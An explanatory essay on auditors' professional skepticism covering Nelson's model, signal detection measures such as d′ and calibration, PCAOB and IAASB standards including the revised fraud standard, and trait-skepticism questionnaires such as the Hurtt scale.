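# Professional skepticism in auditors and inspectors, and whether it can be trained

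## What an auditor doubts, and how doubt can be scored

Auditing standards require the accountants who check companies' accounts to have an attitude of professional skepticism, which combines a questioning mind with a critical assessment of evidence. Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory*, report that inspectors around the world often name a lack of skepticism as a root cause of deficient audits, but that neither regulators nor practitioners have worked out how to measure skepticism.

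A training course can make auditors doubt more without making them better at identifying which accounts are wrong. Developers who use language models to check other people's work run into the same problem.

### Claims, evidence and red flags

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside auditor gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether the statements present the company's finances fairly. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Under its *AS 1000* (2024), the auditor seeks "reasonable assurance" that the statements contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is a figure or disclosure that is wrong because of error or fraud, and it is material if it is big enough to matter to investors. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance but not certainty, so a properly done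 audit can still miss a material misstatement.

Managers make several claims with each number they report in a company's accounts. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, sorts these claims into five kinds. If a furniture maker's balance sheet shows $4 million of furniture in stock, its managers are claiming that the furniture exists, that the figure leaves nothing out, that $4 million is an appropriate value, that the company owns the furniture, and that the accounts classify and describe it properly. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. An auditor who counts the sofas in the warehouse learns that they exist, but learns very little about whether anyone will buy them.

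Audit evidence includes whatever supports or contradicts these claims. The PCAOB considers evidence from a knowledgeable outside source more reliable than the company's own records, evidence the auditor obtains directly more reliable than second-hand evidence, and original documents more reliable than photocopies. Asking the company's staff is never enough by itself. Riskier claims require more evidence, but more of the same weak evidence does not make up for its poor quality. If two sources disagree, the auditor must do the work needed to resolve the disagreement.

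Auditors rarely test every entry in an account. More often they draw a sample or use red flags to pick out suspicious entries. A red flag is evidence that a misstatement may exist, such as a large sale dated the day before the year ends, a missing shipping record, or a manager whose explanation changes. Honest companies also make large year-end sales and lose paperwork, and this overlap causes most of the difficulty in exercising skepticism well.

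*Enhancing Auditor Professional Skepticism* (Glover and Prawitt, 2013), commissioned by the six largest accounting networks, argues that auditors should be more skeptical when the risk is higher. They need more evidence when they see signs of fraud, have already found errors, or are checking figures that rest on complex judgment. They need less for a routine entry with none of these, and an asset balance that is clearly immaterial and carries no risk may need no work beyond the initial risk assessment. The paper also warns that skepticism without accounting and industry expertise does not produce good judgment.

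### Nelson's model: from evidence to judgment to action

Much of the later research builds on a model that the accounting scholar Mark Nelson set out in *A model and literature review of professional skepticism in auditing* (2009). The model begins with evidence. In the furniture maker's audit, this might be a $600,000 sale dated 30 December with no shipping record in the file.

How the auditor interprets this depends on knowledge, traits and incentives. Someone who has learned how companies pull next year's sales into this year will see the missing record as a possible sign of that practice, while someone who has not may see only untidy filing. Some people are also slower than others to accept a story. An auditor who is over budget, or whose firm badly wants to keep the client, has reasons to find the innocent explanation convincing, while the prospect of an inspection or a lawsuit gives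 the auditor reasons to doubt it.

Together, these factors produce a skeptical judgment, which is an assessment that the risk of misstatement is raised. (Nelson leans toward presumptive doubt, the view that a skeptical auditor starts from some disbelief, but other writers dispute this.) The judgment affects the audit only if it leads to a skeptical action, such as gathering more evidence or telling a superior. In Nelson's account, that happens only when the judgment passes some threshold. Knowledge, traits and incentives also affect this step. The auditor must know which test would settle the matter, be willing to ask an irritated finance director for the delivery note, and have time to do it.

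Two auditors can therefore reach the same judgment about the December sale, but only one makes a phone call to follow up. An auditor who never noticed the problem and one who noticed but did not pursue it may leave identical files. Lessons in spotting sales recorded too early might help the first of these but would not help the second.

Nolder and Kadous, summarizing Nelson's model, list experience and training alongside the other influences. In the model, experience and training work by building knowledge. Nelson treats traits as fixed before audit training begins, and a firm changes incentives through pay, deadlines and supervision. On this model, then, a course on skepticism can teach an auditor what fraud looks like and which documents to ask for, but it cannot make a trusting person more doubting by nature. If Nelson is right, much of the talk about instilling a skeptical attitude in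 auditors is about teaching them more auditing.

Nolder and Kadous define skepticism differently, as a mindset plus an attitude. In psychology, a mindset is a set of judgment criteria and thinking procedures that a task activates. An attitude is a set of beliefs and feelings about a particular target, such as a claim by management. Both can change. Mindsets are "sticky", meaning that they carry over from one task to the next, but people switch between them fairly easily when prompted. Nelson's model allows for trait skepticism, a person's stable tendency to doubt and question across situations, while Nolder and Kadous emphasize state skepticism, a temporary level of doubt that the situation arouses. They expect measures tied to a specific audit to predict behavior better than questionnaires about general traits.

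That makes training plausible again, though perhaps only to a limited extent. The next task can undo a mindset that a prompt induced. An auditor who leaves a workshop in a questioning frame of mind may have lost it by the time the year-end files arrive, and only an experiment can settle whether it lasts.

Auditors' experience on the job offers a rough test of whether their skepticism can change at all. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) reviewed research from 2013 to 2015 and concluded that experience generally leads to greater professional skepticism. The older evidence in Nelson's review was less encouraging. Auditors who spend years finding innocent explanations may come to expect them. Even if the newer finding is right, it doesn't show whether experienced auditors are any better at choosing what to doubt.

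According to Nolder and Kadous, most researchers count an auditor as more skeptical if the auditor rates the risk of misstatement higher or asks for more evidence. These measures do not help much here, because both go up when an auditor becomes more suspicious of everything. Nolder and Kadous warn that schemes to make auditors demand more evidence could raise the cost of audits without improving their quality. But they assume that too little skepticism is the usual worry, and they do not address what level is best.

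### More doubt and better doubt

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates the two. It applies whenever someone has to sort things into two kinds on imperfect evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives lie detection, medical diagnosis and factory inspection as examples, and auditing fits just as well.

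In an invented example, a checker reviews 1,000 sales entries, of which 50 are faulty and 950 are sound. The checker flags 30 of the faulty entries, so the hit rate (the share of faulty items flagged) is 60%. The checker also wrongly flags 95 of the sound entries, so the false-alarm rate (the share of sound items flagged) is 10%. Of the checker's 125 flags, 30, or 24%, are correct.

The checker could take one of two courses. The scandals course would present one notorious fraud after another and leave the checker trusting nobody. The checker would then catch 40 of the 50 faulty entries, but also flag 285 sound ones. The documents course would teach how the paperwork behind a real sale differs from the paperwork behind a fake. After that course, the checker would also catch 40 faulty entries, but would flag only 95 sound ones, the same number as at the start.

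| | Faulty entries caught | Sound entries flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 60% | 10% | 24% | 1.53 |
| After the scandals course | 40 of 50 | 285 of 950 | 80% | 30% | 12% | 1.37 |
| After the documents course | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 80% | 10% | 30% | 2.12 |

If the examiner tests the checker only on faulty entries, both courses score 80%. If the examiner counts flags, or hours spent asking for more evidence, the scandals course looks better. Only by including sound entries can the examiner see that the scandals course led the checker to flag 190 more sound entries to find ten more faulty ones.

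The last column is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures discrimination, or how well a checker tells faulty entries from sound ones, regardless of how many the checker flags. Suppose every entry raises some amount of suspicion in the checker. Sound entries raise little on average and faulty entries raise more, but suspicion follows a bell curve within each group, and the two curves overlap. The checker flags an entry when suspicion reaches a threshold. The hit rate is the part of the faulty curve above that threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the part of the sound curve above it.

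Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and raising it lowers both. As Stanislaw and Todorov point out, the only way to increase hits while reducing false alarms is to shrink the overlap. d′ measures how far apart the averages of the two curves are, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z(p) gives the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Before any course, 10% of sound entries lie above the threshold, which places the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the average sound entry. Sixty percent of faulty entries also lie above the threshold, which places it 0.25 standard deviations below the average faulty entry. The two averages are therefore 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 standard deviations apart.

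After the scandals course, the threshold drops to 0.52 above the average sound entry, and the average faulty entry is 1.37 above it. After the documents course, the threshold returns to its starting value of 1.28, and the average faulty entry rises to 2.12. MRC CBU's published lookup table, *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates*, gives the same three values. It marks anything above 2 as atypical, so 2.12 is an unusually good result for a course.

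Under the theory's standard assumptions, if the checker saw one faulty entry and one sound entry side by side, they would correctly pick the faulty one 86% of the time before training, 83% after the scandals course and 93% after the documents course.

The scandals course raised doubt without improving skill. A checker with the original d′ of 1.53 who lowered the threshold enough to flag 40 faulty entries would also have flagged about 232 sound ones, and the checker who took the course flagged 285. This drop in d′, from 1.53 to 1.37, could easily be chance, because with only 50 faulty entries each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2. Even the documents course's gain of 0.59 is only about twice its standard error. Real improvements in skill are hard to detect in experiments with so few planted errors.

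A companion measure, c, describes the threshold. It is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed, and it gives the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the curves. Positive values mean reluctance to flag and negative values mean readiness. The checker starts at 0.51, drops to −0.16 after the scandals course, and stands at 0.22 after the documents course. The last figure can mislead, because the checker is no quicker to flag a sound entry than before; the midpoint has shifted because the faulty curve has moved away. It is safer to read c alongside d′ and the two raw rates.

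d′ has weaknesses of its own. It is independent of the threshold only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates cannot show whether they are. Testing this requires graded answers, such as a suspicion rating from one to six for each entry. When the assumption fails, d′ shifts with the threshold even though the overlap has not changed, which is another reason to make little of the scandals course's small drop.

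Percentage correct is a simpler score but a much worse one. The checker sorts 88.5% of entries correctly before training, 70.5% after the scandals course and 89.5% after the documents course, while a checker who flags nothing gets 95%. According to Ramsay and Tubbs (2005), in *Analysis of Diagnostic Tasks in Accounting Research Using Signal Detection Theory*, most accounting research on tasks of this kind has used percentage correct, which does not control for a general tendency to favor one answer. They reanalyzed data related to two published accounting studies using signal detection methods and reached revised conclusions. Older findings about auditors' accuracy therefore deserve some caution.

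Stanislaw and Todorov cite work on juries in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. Telling an auditor to "be more skeptical" is quite similar to giving those instructions. Stanislaw and Todorov also describe quality-control inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This usually happens because the inspectors' threshold for calling an item faulty rises, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors were instead becoming less able to see the faults.

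A lower threshold can still be the right choice. The scandals course produced ten extra catches and 190 extra false alarms, or 19 for each catch. That is worthwhile if a missed misstatement costs investors a hundred times what a needless check costs the audit firm. Karim and Siegel (1998), in *A signal detection theory approach to analyzing the efficiency*, applied the theory to fraud by managers and concluded that auditors must accept disproportionate false-alarm rates to stay effective, and more so as misses become costlier relative to false alarms. But a firm can probably lower its auditors' threshold with a memo. It is much harder to see how a memo could match the documents course, which produced the same ten extra catches with no extra false alarms.

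### Calibration

Some checkers give probabilities instead of flags, and these also need a test of calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual error rates. If a calibrated checker gives each item in a group a 20% chance of being wrong, one in five of those items is wrong.

A checker can be perfectly calibrated without opening a single file. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 entries are faulty and the checker writes "5%" beside every one. The estimates match the actual error rate, but they are useless for telling faulty entries from sound ones. Every threshold flags either all the entries or none, and d′ is zero. Shown a faulty entry and a sound one side by side, this checker could only guess which was faulty.

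Conversely, a checker can separate faulty entries from sound ones perfectly and still give badly inaccurate probabilities. If a checker writes "60%" beside every faulty entry and "40%" beside every sound one, the correct numbers would have been 100% and 0%. This is a better failure than giving every entry the same score, because anyone with a record of past results can correct the probabilities, while no correction can make identical scores show which entries are faulty.

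Doubting in proportion to the evidence requires both discrimination and calibration. After the documents course, a calibrated checker would put the risk at about 30% for each flagged entry and about 1% for each of the others. After the scandals course, the risk for a flagged entry is only 12%. A checker who still puts it at one in four, which was about right before the course, overstates the risk twofold on 325 entries.

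## How auditing standards define professional skepticism

Auditing standards define professional skepticism as an attitude, without specifying a hit rate or probability. The two most important definitions come from the PCAOB and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) that many countries adopt or adapt.

### The definitions in force

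The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 200* (ISA 200) sets out the auditor's general duties. Paragraph 13(l) defines professional skepticism as "an attitude that includes a questioning mind", alertness to conditions that may indicate a misstatement, and a critical assessment of audit evidence. Paragraph 15 requires the auditor to plan and perform the audit with professional skepticism, recognizing that the financial statements may contain a material misstatement.

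The PCAOB's definition is in paragraph .11 of AS 1000, which applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. It starts from the same questioning mind and critical assessment, and then lists five elements. An auditor who exercises skepticism:

1. evaluates evidence objectively, whether it supports or contradicts management's claims, and considers whether there is enough of it and whether it is relevant and reliable;
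2. stays alert to conditions that may indicate a misstatement;
3. does not settle for evidence that is less than persuasive;
4. does not assume that management is honest, or that it is dishonest;
5. considers possible bias, both management's and the auditor's own.

ISA 200's definition does not mention the auditor's own bias. The PCAOB's *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024), the release explaining its new standard, gives the board's reasons for including that bias in the standard. Auditors have an interest in avoiding conflict with management, meeting the company's filing deadline, getting good client satisfaction ratings, keeping audit costs low and selling the client other services. They may also look mainly for evidence that fits what they already believe, or trust the output of an automated system when other information contradicts it. Several commenters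 found the reference to auditor bias unclear, and two asked what auditors would have to document to show compliance. The board kept the reference and added no documentation requirement.

The draft had also extended the critical assessment from audit evidence to all "information related to the audit". The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents US audit firms, objected that the proposed definition was too broad and gave auditors no framework for complying consistently. The PCAOB narrowed the phrase to cover audit evidence and other information that auditors obtain to comply with its rules. This other information includes the hours that other accounting firms report for the form on which the lead auditor discloses who took part in the audit.

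The PCAOB's *AS 1015*, which AS 1000 replaced, stated that the auditor "neither assumes that management is dishonest nor assumes unquestioned honesty". Unlike AS 1000, which treats the two assumptions alike, it ruled out any assumption of dishonesty but only an *unquestioned* assumption of honesty. An auditor could therefore start by supposing that the managers were honest and stay open to correction.

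AS 1015 also required auditors not to accept less than persuasive evidence "because of a belief that management is honest". AS 1000 omits that reason, so its rule also covers auditors who accept such evidence for other reasons, such as a deadline. But the PCAOB describes the five elements of professional skepticism in AS 1000 as largely consistent with its earlier requirements, and the new wording may change little about how auditors work.

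### The neutral view and presumptive doubt

The fourth element of AS 1000 expresses the neutral view, in which a skeptical auditor assumes neither honesty nor dishonesty and weighs evidence evenly. Under the rival view, called presumptive doubt, the auditor leans toward disbelief until the evidence is persuasive.

Nelson's definition of skepticism leans toward presumptive doubt. He says auditors show skepticism through judgments and decisions that reflect a heightened assessment of the risk that a claim is wrong, given the information they have. A more skeptical auditor therefore needs more or better evidence before accepting a claim. Nelson admits that an auditor can be too skeptical in this sense and design an inefficient, overly expensive audit.

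On the neutral view, an auditor can hardly be "too skeptical", because someone who disbelieves managers without grounds has assumed dishonesty and so has failed to be skeptical at all. The two camps can agree that an auditor doubted too much and still disagree about whether that auditor was very skeptical or not skeptical enough. A training course that raises skepticism in Nelson's sense might therefore lower it in the PCAOB's.

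An invented case shows how much the two views differ in practice. A furniture maker's customers owe it $10 million. Some of them won't pay, so the company subtracts an allowance for bad debts. The allowance was 5% of what customers owed last year and is 2% this year, which makes profit $300,000 higher than it would have been at the old rate. The finance director explains that the company stopped selling to its shakiest retailers in the spring. This is plausible, but nothing in the audit file corroborates it.

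Inquiry alone is never enough under the PCAOB's evidence rules, so neither kind of auditor can just record the explanation. Both would ask which retailers the company dropped, check the sales records, and see how much the remaining customers paid after the year ended, but they would differ on when to stop checking.

Suppose that each independent piece of support is four times as likely to turn up if the explanation is true as if it is false, and that every auditor accepts the explanation once the chance that it is false drops below 10%. Each piece then divides the odds of falsehood by four. An auditor who starts with an 80% chance that the explanation is false has odds of 4 to 1. Three pieces of support lower these to 1 to 1, then 1 to 4, then 1 to 16, which is a chance of about 6%.

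| Chance that the explanation is false | After one piece of support | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% at the start | 6%, accepts | | |
| 50% at the start | 20% | 6%, accepts | |
| 80% at the start | 50% | 20% | 6%, accepts |

An auditor who starts with an 80% expectation that an explanation is false presumes doubt. It is harder to say whether 50% or 20% is the neutral starting point. If only one in five explanations of this kind is false, the auditor who starts at 20% is calibrated and the one who starts at 50% leans toward disbelief, even though 50% seems to match the wording "assume neither honesty nor dishonesty." Neither AS 1000 nor ISA 200 specifies which of the two starting points meets its requirement.

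Given the same evidence on a hundred such explanations, all three auditors would rank them in the same order, from most to least doubtful. Starting with more suspicion has the same effect as lowering the threshold, and doesn't make an auditor better at telling sound explanations from false ones. The additional tests can improve that ability because they add information, but they would help just as much if a supervisor told a trusting auditor to run them.

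Glover and Prawitt propose a compromise in which skepticism rises with risk, along a continuum from a neutral mindset to presumptive or even complete doubt. This fits the arithmetic above, where the right starting point depends on how often such explanations turn out to be false. But somebody has to assess the risk first. The PCAOB notes that an auditor who lacks skepticism at that stage may fail to identify the risks, and such an auditor would then choose the trusting end of the continuum and believe it was justified.

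Which view better predicts what auditors do is a separate, empirical question, and researchers have used questionnaires to test it.

### Where fraud standards lean toward doubt

The general standards are neutral about managers, but the standards on fraud come closer to presumptive doubt. An older version of the PCAOB's fraud standard required auditors to keep the possibility of fraud in mind, whatever they believed about management's honesty. The IAASB's international standard on fraud, *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), requires auditors to presume that there are risks of fraud in how the company records revenue. An auditor who decides that this presumption does not apply must document why. Auditors must also presume that managers might override the company's controls, for example by ordering a false entry in the ledger. This second presumption applies in every audit, whatever the auditors think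 of the managers, and they must test ledger entries because of it.

These are presumptions about risk, which are weaker than presumptions about people. An auditor can accept that revenue fraud is possible at the furniture maker and still think it very unlikely. The presumptions require the auditor to look even when no red flag has appeared.

The PCAOB blurred this difference when it explained AS 1000. In 2000, an expert panel on audit effectiveness had recommended a phase of forensic-style work in which auditors would "presume the possibility of dishonesty at various levels of management". When an investor group reminded the PCAOB of this recommendation, the board replied that presuming that management is dishonest would have implications well beyond professional skepticism. But the panel had recommended presuming only that dishonesty was possible, which is roughly what the older US fraud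 standard already required.

### The proposal for a "suspicious mindset"

The IAASB considered a stricter requirement in 2020, after a run of corporate scandals. The German payments company Wirecard had just filed for insolvency after admitting that about $2.6 billion of its reported assets probably did not exist. In its discussion paper *Fraud and Going Concern in an Audit of Financial Statements*, the board asked whether requiring a "suspicious mindset" would help auditors identify fraud and, if so, whether the requirement should apply to all audits or only some.

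Sir Donald Brydon, who reviewed the quality of British auditing in 2019, supported this idea. He recommended training auditors in forensic accounting and fraud awareness so that they could apply deep suspicion where circumstances called for it. The IAASB reported the objection that managers who sense the auditor's suspicion may become less forthcoming, and an auditor depends on them for records and explanations. In the furniture maker's case, a finance director who feels accused might produce only the documents that the auditor specifically requests.

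Japan had already tried something similar in its 2013 standard on fraud risks, which requires auditors to exercise increased skepticism when they decide whether there is a suspicion of material fraud, and to do more extensive work if there is. Some observers believed the standard had improved audits, but when the IAASB wrote its paper, nobody had directly analyzed whether it had.

The IAASB also conceded that asking auditors to be "more skeptical" would not by itself change their behavior. It listed alternatives, including rules against favoring evidence that supports management and stronger verbs in the standards, such as "challenge" and "question".

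The paper also described a suggestion that a standard could tell auditors to start from "the allowance is too low" instead of "the allowance is adequate". The idea has some experimental support. Fukukawa and Mock (2011) found that auditors were less likely to confirm a claim when it was worded negatively. Negative wording might sharpen their search for contrary evidence, but the fall in confirmations could equally come from auditors rejecting more claims of every kind, including sound ones.

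The board left the suspicious mindset out of its later proposal to revise the fraud standard. It received 89 responses to its 2024 draft, and some respondents asked for the idea again, along with the stronger verbs. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) records that the board refused both to avoid blurring the line between an audit of financial statements and a forensic audit. This was a retreat on the verbs, which the board's own discussion paper had offered as an example of a useful change.

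The forensic objection has some merit. Elsewhere in the same document, the board notes that investigators may have legal powers to seize documents and interrogate people, which auditors lack. Suspicion may be less useful without those powers. But auditors don't need them to challenge what they are told, so the objection doesn't justify avoiding the word "challenge". The board's refusal also leaves the factual question from 2020 unanswered, because it rests on the role of an audit and offers no evidence on whether suspicious auditors find more fraud.

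### What the revised fraud standard changes

All 16 members of the IAASB voted for ISA 240 (Revised) in March 2025, and the board issued it that July. It applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. For companies with calendar-year accounts, auditors will first use it on the 2027 accounts, so there are no results to examine yet.

The revision removed two passages about trust. The old text required auditors to maintain skepticism "notwithstanding" their past experience of management's honesty and integrity. The new text keeps the requirement but drops the reference to past experience. The aim is for auditors to approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes", according to *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025), a guide by the IAASB's staff.

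Some respondents thought this change backfired because the old phrase had warned auditors to set their good impressions aside. The board accepted that the phrase had been meant that way but thought it could draw attention away from the current audit. Both readings are reasonable, but the edit probably has little effect because the duty itself is unchanged. ISA 200 has also been more lenient in that, under its 2014 text, auditors cannot be expected to disregard their past experience of managers' honesty. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, reproduced that text in *Professional Skepticism in the 2014 IAASB Handbook*.

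The other deletion caused more argument. The old fraud standard allowed auditors to accept records and documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Accounting firms and professional bodies wanted to keep this provision because they feared that removing it would make auditors responsible for authenticating every invoice. Regulators wanted the board to remove the same principle from ISA 200 as well. The board removed it only from the fraud standard and passed the question of ISA 200 to a separate project on audit evidence.

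Under the international standards, an auditor may begin by assuming that a delivery note is genuine, but not that the manager who hands it over is honest. The auditor must investigate if something suggests that the note is forged, but does not have to design tests to look for forgeries. This is a sensible way to save work when most paperwork is real, but it means that auditors start out inclined to trust documents, even though fraud by managers often involves false ones.

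Paragraph 42 is the addition most relevant to skepticism. It requires auditors responding to a fraud risk to design and perform their tests without bias toward obtaining evidence that supports management's claims or toward excluding evidence that contradicts them. In the bad-debt case, an auditor who checked only the furniture maker's five largest customers, all of whom pay promptly, would find plenty of support for the 2% allowance. An unbiased test would include the old unpaid invoices, where any shortfall would show up.

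Both halves of paragraph 42 guard against being too easy on management. An auditor who looked only for evidence against the allowance would not break the paragraph's literal terms, but would fall short of the critical assessment in ISA 200 and the objective evaluation in AS 1000. This focus is understandable, because managers prepare the accounts and supply much of the evidence, but it makes the requirement one-sided, even though the board presents it as one about avoiding bias.

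Other requirements are more specific. Auditors must review how management's earlier estimates turned out, to help identify fraud risks in the current year. If the furniture maker's allowance had proved too small three years running, raising profit each time, the finance director's explanation would deserve less credit this year. Auditors must also investigate when people at the company give inconsistent answers, and the revised text extends this duty to answers from internal auditors and other staff. These requirements tie doubt to particular evidence, and they probably help auditors tell when doubt is warranted more than a general instruction to have a questioning mind does.

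### A duty without a measure

None of these texts states how much doubt is enough. In October 2022, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission referred to "appropriate levels" of skepticism in *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, without saying what level is appropriate. The word "persuasive" doesn't specify an amount of evidence either, since the three auditors in the table found the same explanation persuasive after one, two and three pieces of support. The IAASB also warns that when people at a company collude, an auditor may find false evidence persuasive.

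The standards give no way to measure skepticism. The PCAOB expects auditors to demonstrate it by documenting the procedures they performed and the conclusions they reached. Those records show what an auditor did, but not whether the auditor missed a red flag or let it go. One commenter on AS 1000 pointed out that little research supported the assumption that auditors can stay consistently skeptical for a whole audit. Only observation can establish whether auditors carry out the duty that the standards define.

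Regulators usually name missing skepticism after something has gone wrong, so hindsight can bias their judgment. Suppose auditors accepted 170 explanations like the finance director's, judging that each had a 1 in 17 chance of being false. If they were well calibrated, ten of the explanations were false. Investigators who later open those ten files will find in each one an auditor who believed a false story on limited evidence, and they will be strongly tempted to conclude that the auditor was not skeptical enough. Nobody opens the other 160 files, because nothing went wrong, but they contain the same quality of evidence and the same decision.

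An investigator can't tell from the ten failures alone whether the auditors should have doubted more. The investigator would also need to know how many sound explanations the auditors would have rejected, or spent money checking further, under a stricter policy.

Audit firms raised a similar worry about how the draft of AS 1000 described professional judgment. They feared the description would turn any breach of the rules into proof of bad judgment and let others challenge auditors' decisions in hindsight. The PCAOB replied that it had not intended this and removed the wording at issue. The worry applies at least as strongly to skepticism, which is harder to see in an audit file than a reasoned decision.

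The hindsight objection doesn't excuse every failure. If the auditor accepted the 2% allowance on the finance director's word alone, that was a breach at the time, even if every customer later paid. An inspector can establish this without knowing whether they did. Hindsight is also less of a problem in routine inspections, because they include companies that have not collapsed. It distorts an inspector's judgment most when the auditor gathered some evidence and the dispute is over whether it was enough.

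Defenders of the standards can reply that a principle has to fit many situations. The same definition governs audits of a global bank and a furniture maker, and covers both a routine rent payment and a year-end sale with no shipping record. Any fixed amount of doubt would be too much for some of these and too little for others. The IAASB's staff similarly write that there is no single way to demonstrate professional skepticism. The specific duties add requirements that the principle lacks and that an inspector can check, such as reviewing past estimates and following up inconsistent answers.

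This is a good reason not to write a number into ISA 200, but a weaker reason for having no measure at all. The IAASB's criteria for a good standard include enforceability, meaning that someone can ascertain how far an auditor has complied. Checking procedures does this only in part, because an auditor can complete every required step and still doubt the wrong things. Hit rates and false-alarm rates over many claims could provide a measure without prescribing how much to doubt any one claim.

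## Questionnaires that measure skepticism as a trait

Auditing standards provide no measure of professional skepticism, so researchers have mostly relied on questionnaires. The best known is the Hurtt scale, a measure of trait skepticism that the accounting scholar Kathy Hurtt published in 2010. Earlier researchers had no coherent measure and used proxies such as distrust, suspicion and independence, according to Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*. Khan and Oczkowski (2021), in *The link between trait and state professional skepticism*, found 35 studies that had used the Hurtt scale. Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey, in *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms’ Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, report that some international audit firms have also used it to give staff feedback in training.

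### How the Hurtt scale works

Respondents use a six-point scale to rate their agreement with 30 statements about themselves, such as "I take my time when making decisions". The statements cover six characteristics, which Hurtt sorted into three groups. A questioning mind, suspension of judgment and the search for knowledge concern how a person examines evidence. Interpersonal understanding concerns why people behave as they do. Self-confidence and autonomy concern whether a person will act on what they have learned.

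The scale therefore covers traits behind both skeptical judgment and skeptical action. An auditor who wonders about the furniture maker's December sale with no shipping record, but lacks the confidence to press the finance director about it, could get the same total as one who is confident enough to press anyone but never thinks to question the sale. The six characteristics don't include knowledge of accounting, which is what training builds in Nelson's model.

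Researchers score the scale by reversing the answers to eight statements and adding up all 30. Totals can range from 30 to 180, and no total marks the right amount of skepticism. In Hurtt's samples, students averaged 132.7 and professionals 138.6. Khan and Oczkowski put the average across later studies at 135.2, or about 4.5 per statement, so the typical respondent mildly agrees with statements that describe a skeptical person. The standard deviation was 14.3 points, or roughly half a step per statement, among the 253 experienced German auditors whom Koch and colleagues tested.

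Hurtt's 200 auditors gave consistent answers, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha is closer to 1 when people who agree with one statement are more likely to agree with the others. The German auditors' alpha was 0.87, and the average across studies is about 0.85, with a range from 0.68 to 0.97. These are good figures, but a long questionnaire can reach them quite easily. With 30 statements, an average correlation of only 0.18 between pairs of statements gives an alpha of 0.87. Alpha is also calculated from a single sitting, so it is not evidence that the trait is stable. Testing stability requires the same people to complete the scale twice.

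With an alpha of 0.87, one person's score still has a typical error of about five points (14.3 × √(1 − 0.87)). If one trainee scores 130 and another 138, there is roughly a 15% chance that the lower scorer really has more of whatever the scale measures. This error matters little when a researcher compares groups of a hundred, but it matters more when a firm tells an individual trainee to be more skeptical.

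### Whether the six characteristics hold together

Researchers usually use factor analysis to test whether a questionnaire measures the separate characteristics its designer intended. It groups statements whose answers rise and fall together. If Hurtt's questionnaire works as intended, its 30 statements should fall into six groups that match the six characteristics.

In Germany, Koch and colleagues found that almost all the statements fell into the expected groups. The two exceptions had also failed to fit in Hurtt's data, so they are probably not due to chance. Koch's participants were more experienced than Hurtt's (11.7 years on average against 4.8) and were supervised in person, whereas Hurtt's auditors had answered online.

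One of the two statements that didn't fit is "I usually notice inconsistencies in explanations". Hurtt meant it to measure a questioning mind, but it went mostly with autonomy in Hurtt's data and with self-esteem in the German data. Agreeing with it is close to claiming skill at detecting errors, and the people who agree seem to be those who think well of themselves. They may be right about their skill, but the questionnaire doesn't test it. Unfortunately, the questioning-mind group, whose name appears in the auditing standards, was also the least consistent of the six, with an alpha of 0.62 against 0.75 to 0.88 for the others.

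Results from other countries are more mixed. Researchers who gave an Arabic version of Hurtt's scale to 585 students in Qatar found seven factors, only three of which were close to hers. In *An empirical evaluation of future auditors in the U.S.A. and India*, Dickey, Bell and Beldona (2022) found three separate dimensions. In *Exploring Hurtt’s Professional Scepticism Scale for Accounting Students*, Muhammad, Ghani and colleagues (2024) judged the scale appropriate for accounting students, but used 22 modified statements. Researchers have also examined the scale's validity among independent auditors in Turkey.

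Some of this disagreement probably comes from translation, from testing students who have never done an audit, and from the choices that factor analysis leaves to the researcher. But the disagreement makes comparisons between countries doubtful. In the studies that Khan and Oczkowski collected, one group of Lithuanian undergraduates averaged 110.5 and one of American undergraduates 136.3, a gap of almost two standard deviations. It seems unlikely that young Lithuanians are so much less skeptical than young Americans.

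Boritz and colleagues also tested the scale's reliability in 2018, with 275 Canadian undergraduates. According to Khan and Oczkowski's summary, the results did not depend on whether students completed the questionnaire before or after working on an audit case. This is reassuring because many experimenters hand out the scale at the end. But the results did differ between cases with different levels of audit risk. If the students' scores themselves shifted with the case, then the scale measures some state skepticism as well as the trait.

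### Distrust as a rival measure

The main alternative is older and was not designed for auditors. The psychologist Julian Rotter published a 25-item scale of interpersonal trust in 1967, and accounting researchers treat low trust on it as high skepticism. *A Study of Auditors' Skeptical Characteristics and Their Relationship to Skeptical Judgments* (Quadackers, 2009) found three themes in auditors' answers: other people's honesty and integrity, trust in institutions, and exploitation.

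Researchers treat the reversed Rotter scale as a measure of presumptive doubt and the Hurtt scale as a measure of the neutral view. A person can easily score high on one and low on the other, because someone who is curious, patient and independent may still think most people tell the truth.

Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014) compared the two scales in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*. They recruited 96 auditors, from seniors to partners, at a Dutch firm in one of the four largest accounting networks. The experiment included settings where the client's control environment (the general quality of its management and oversight) posed higher or lower risk. The auditors judged whether management's explanation was accurate and how likely fraud was, came up with alternative explanations, and budgeted hours for further work.

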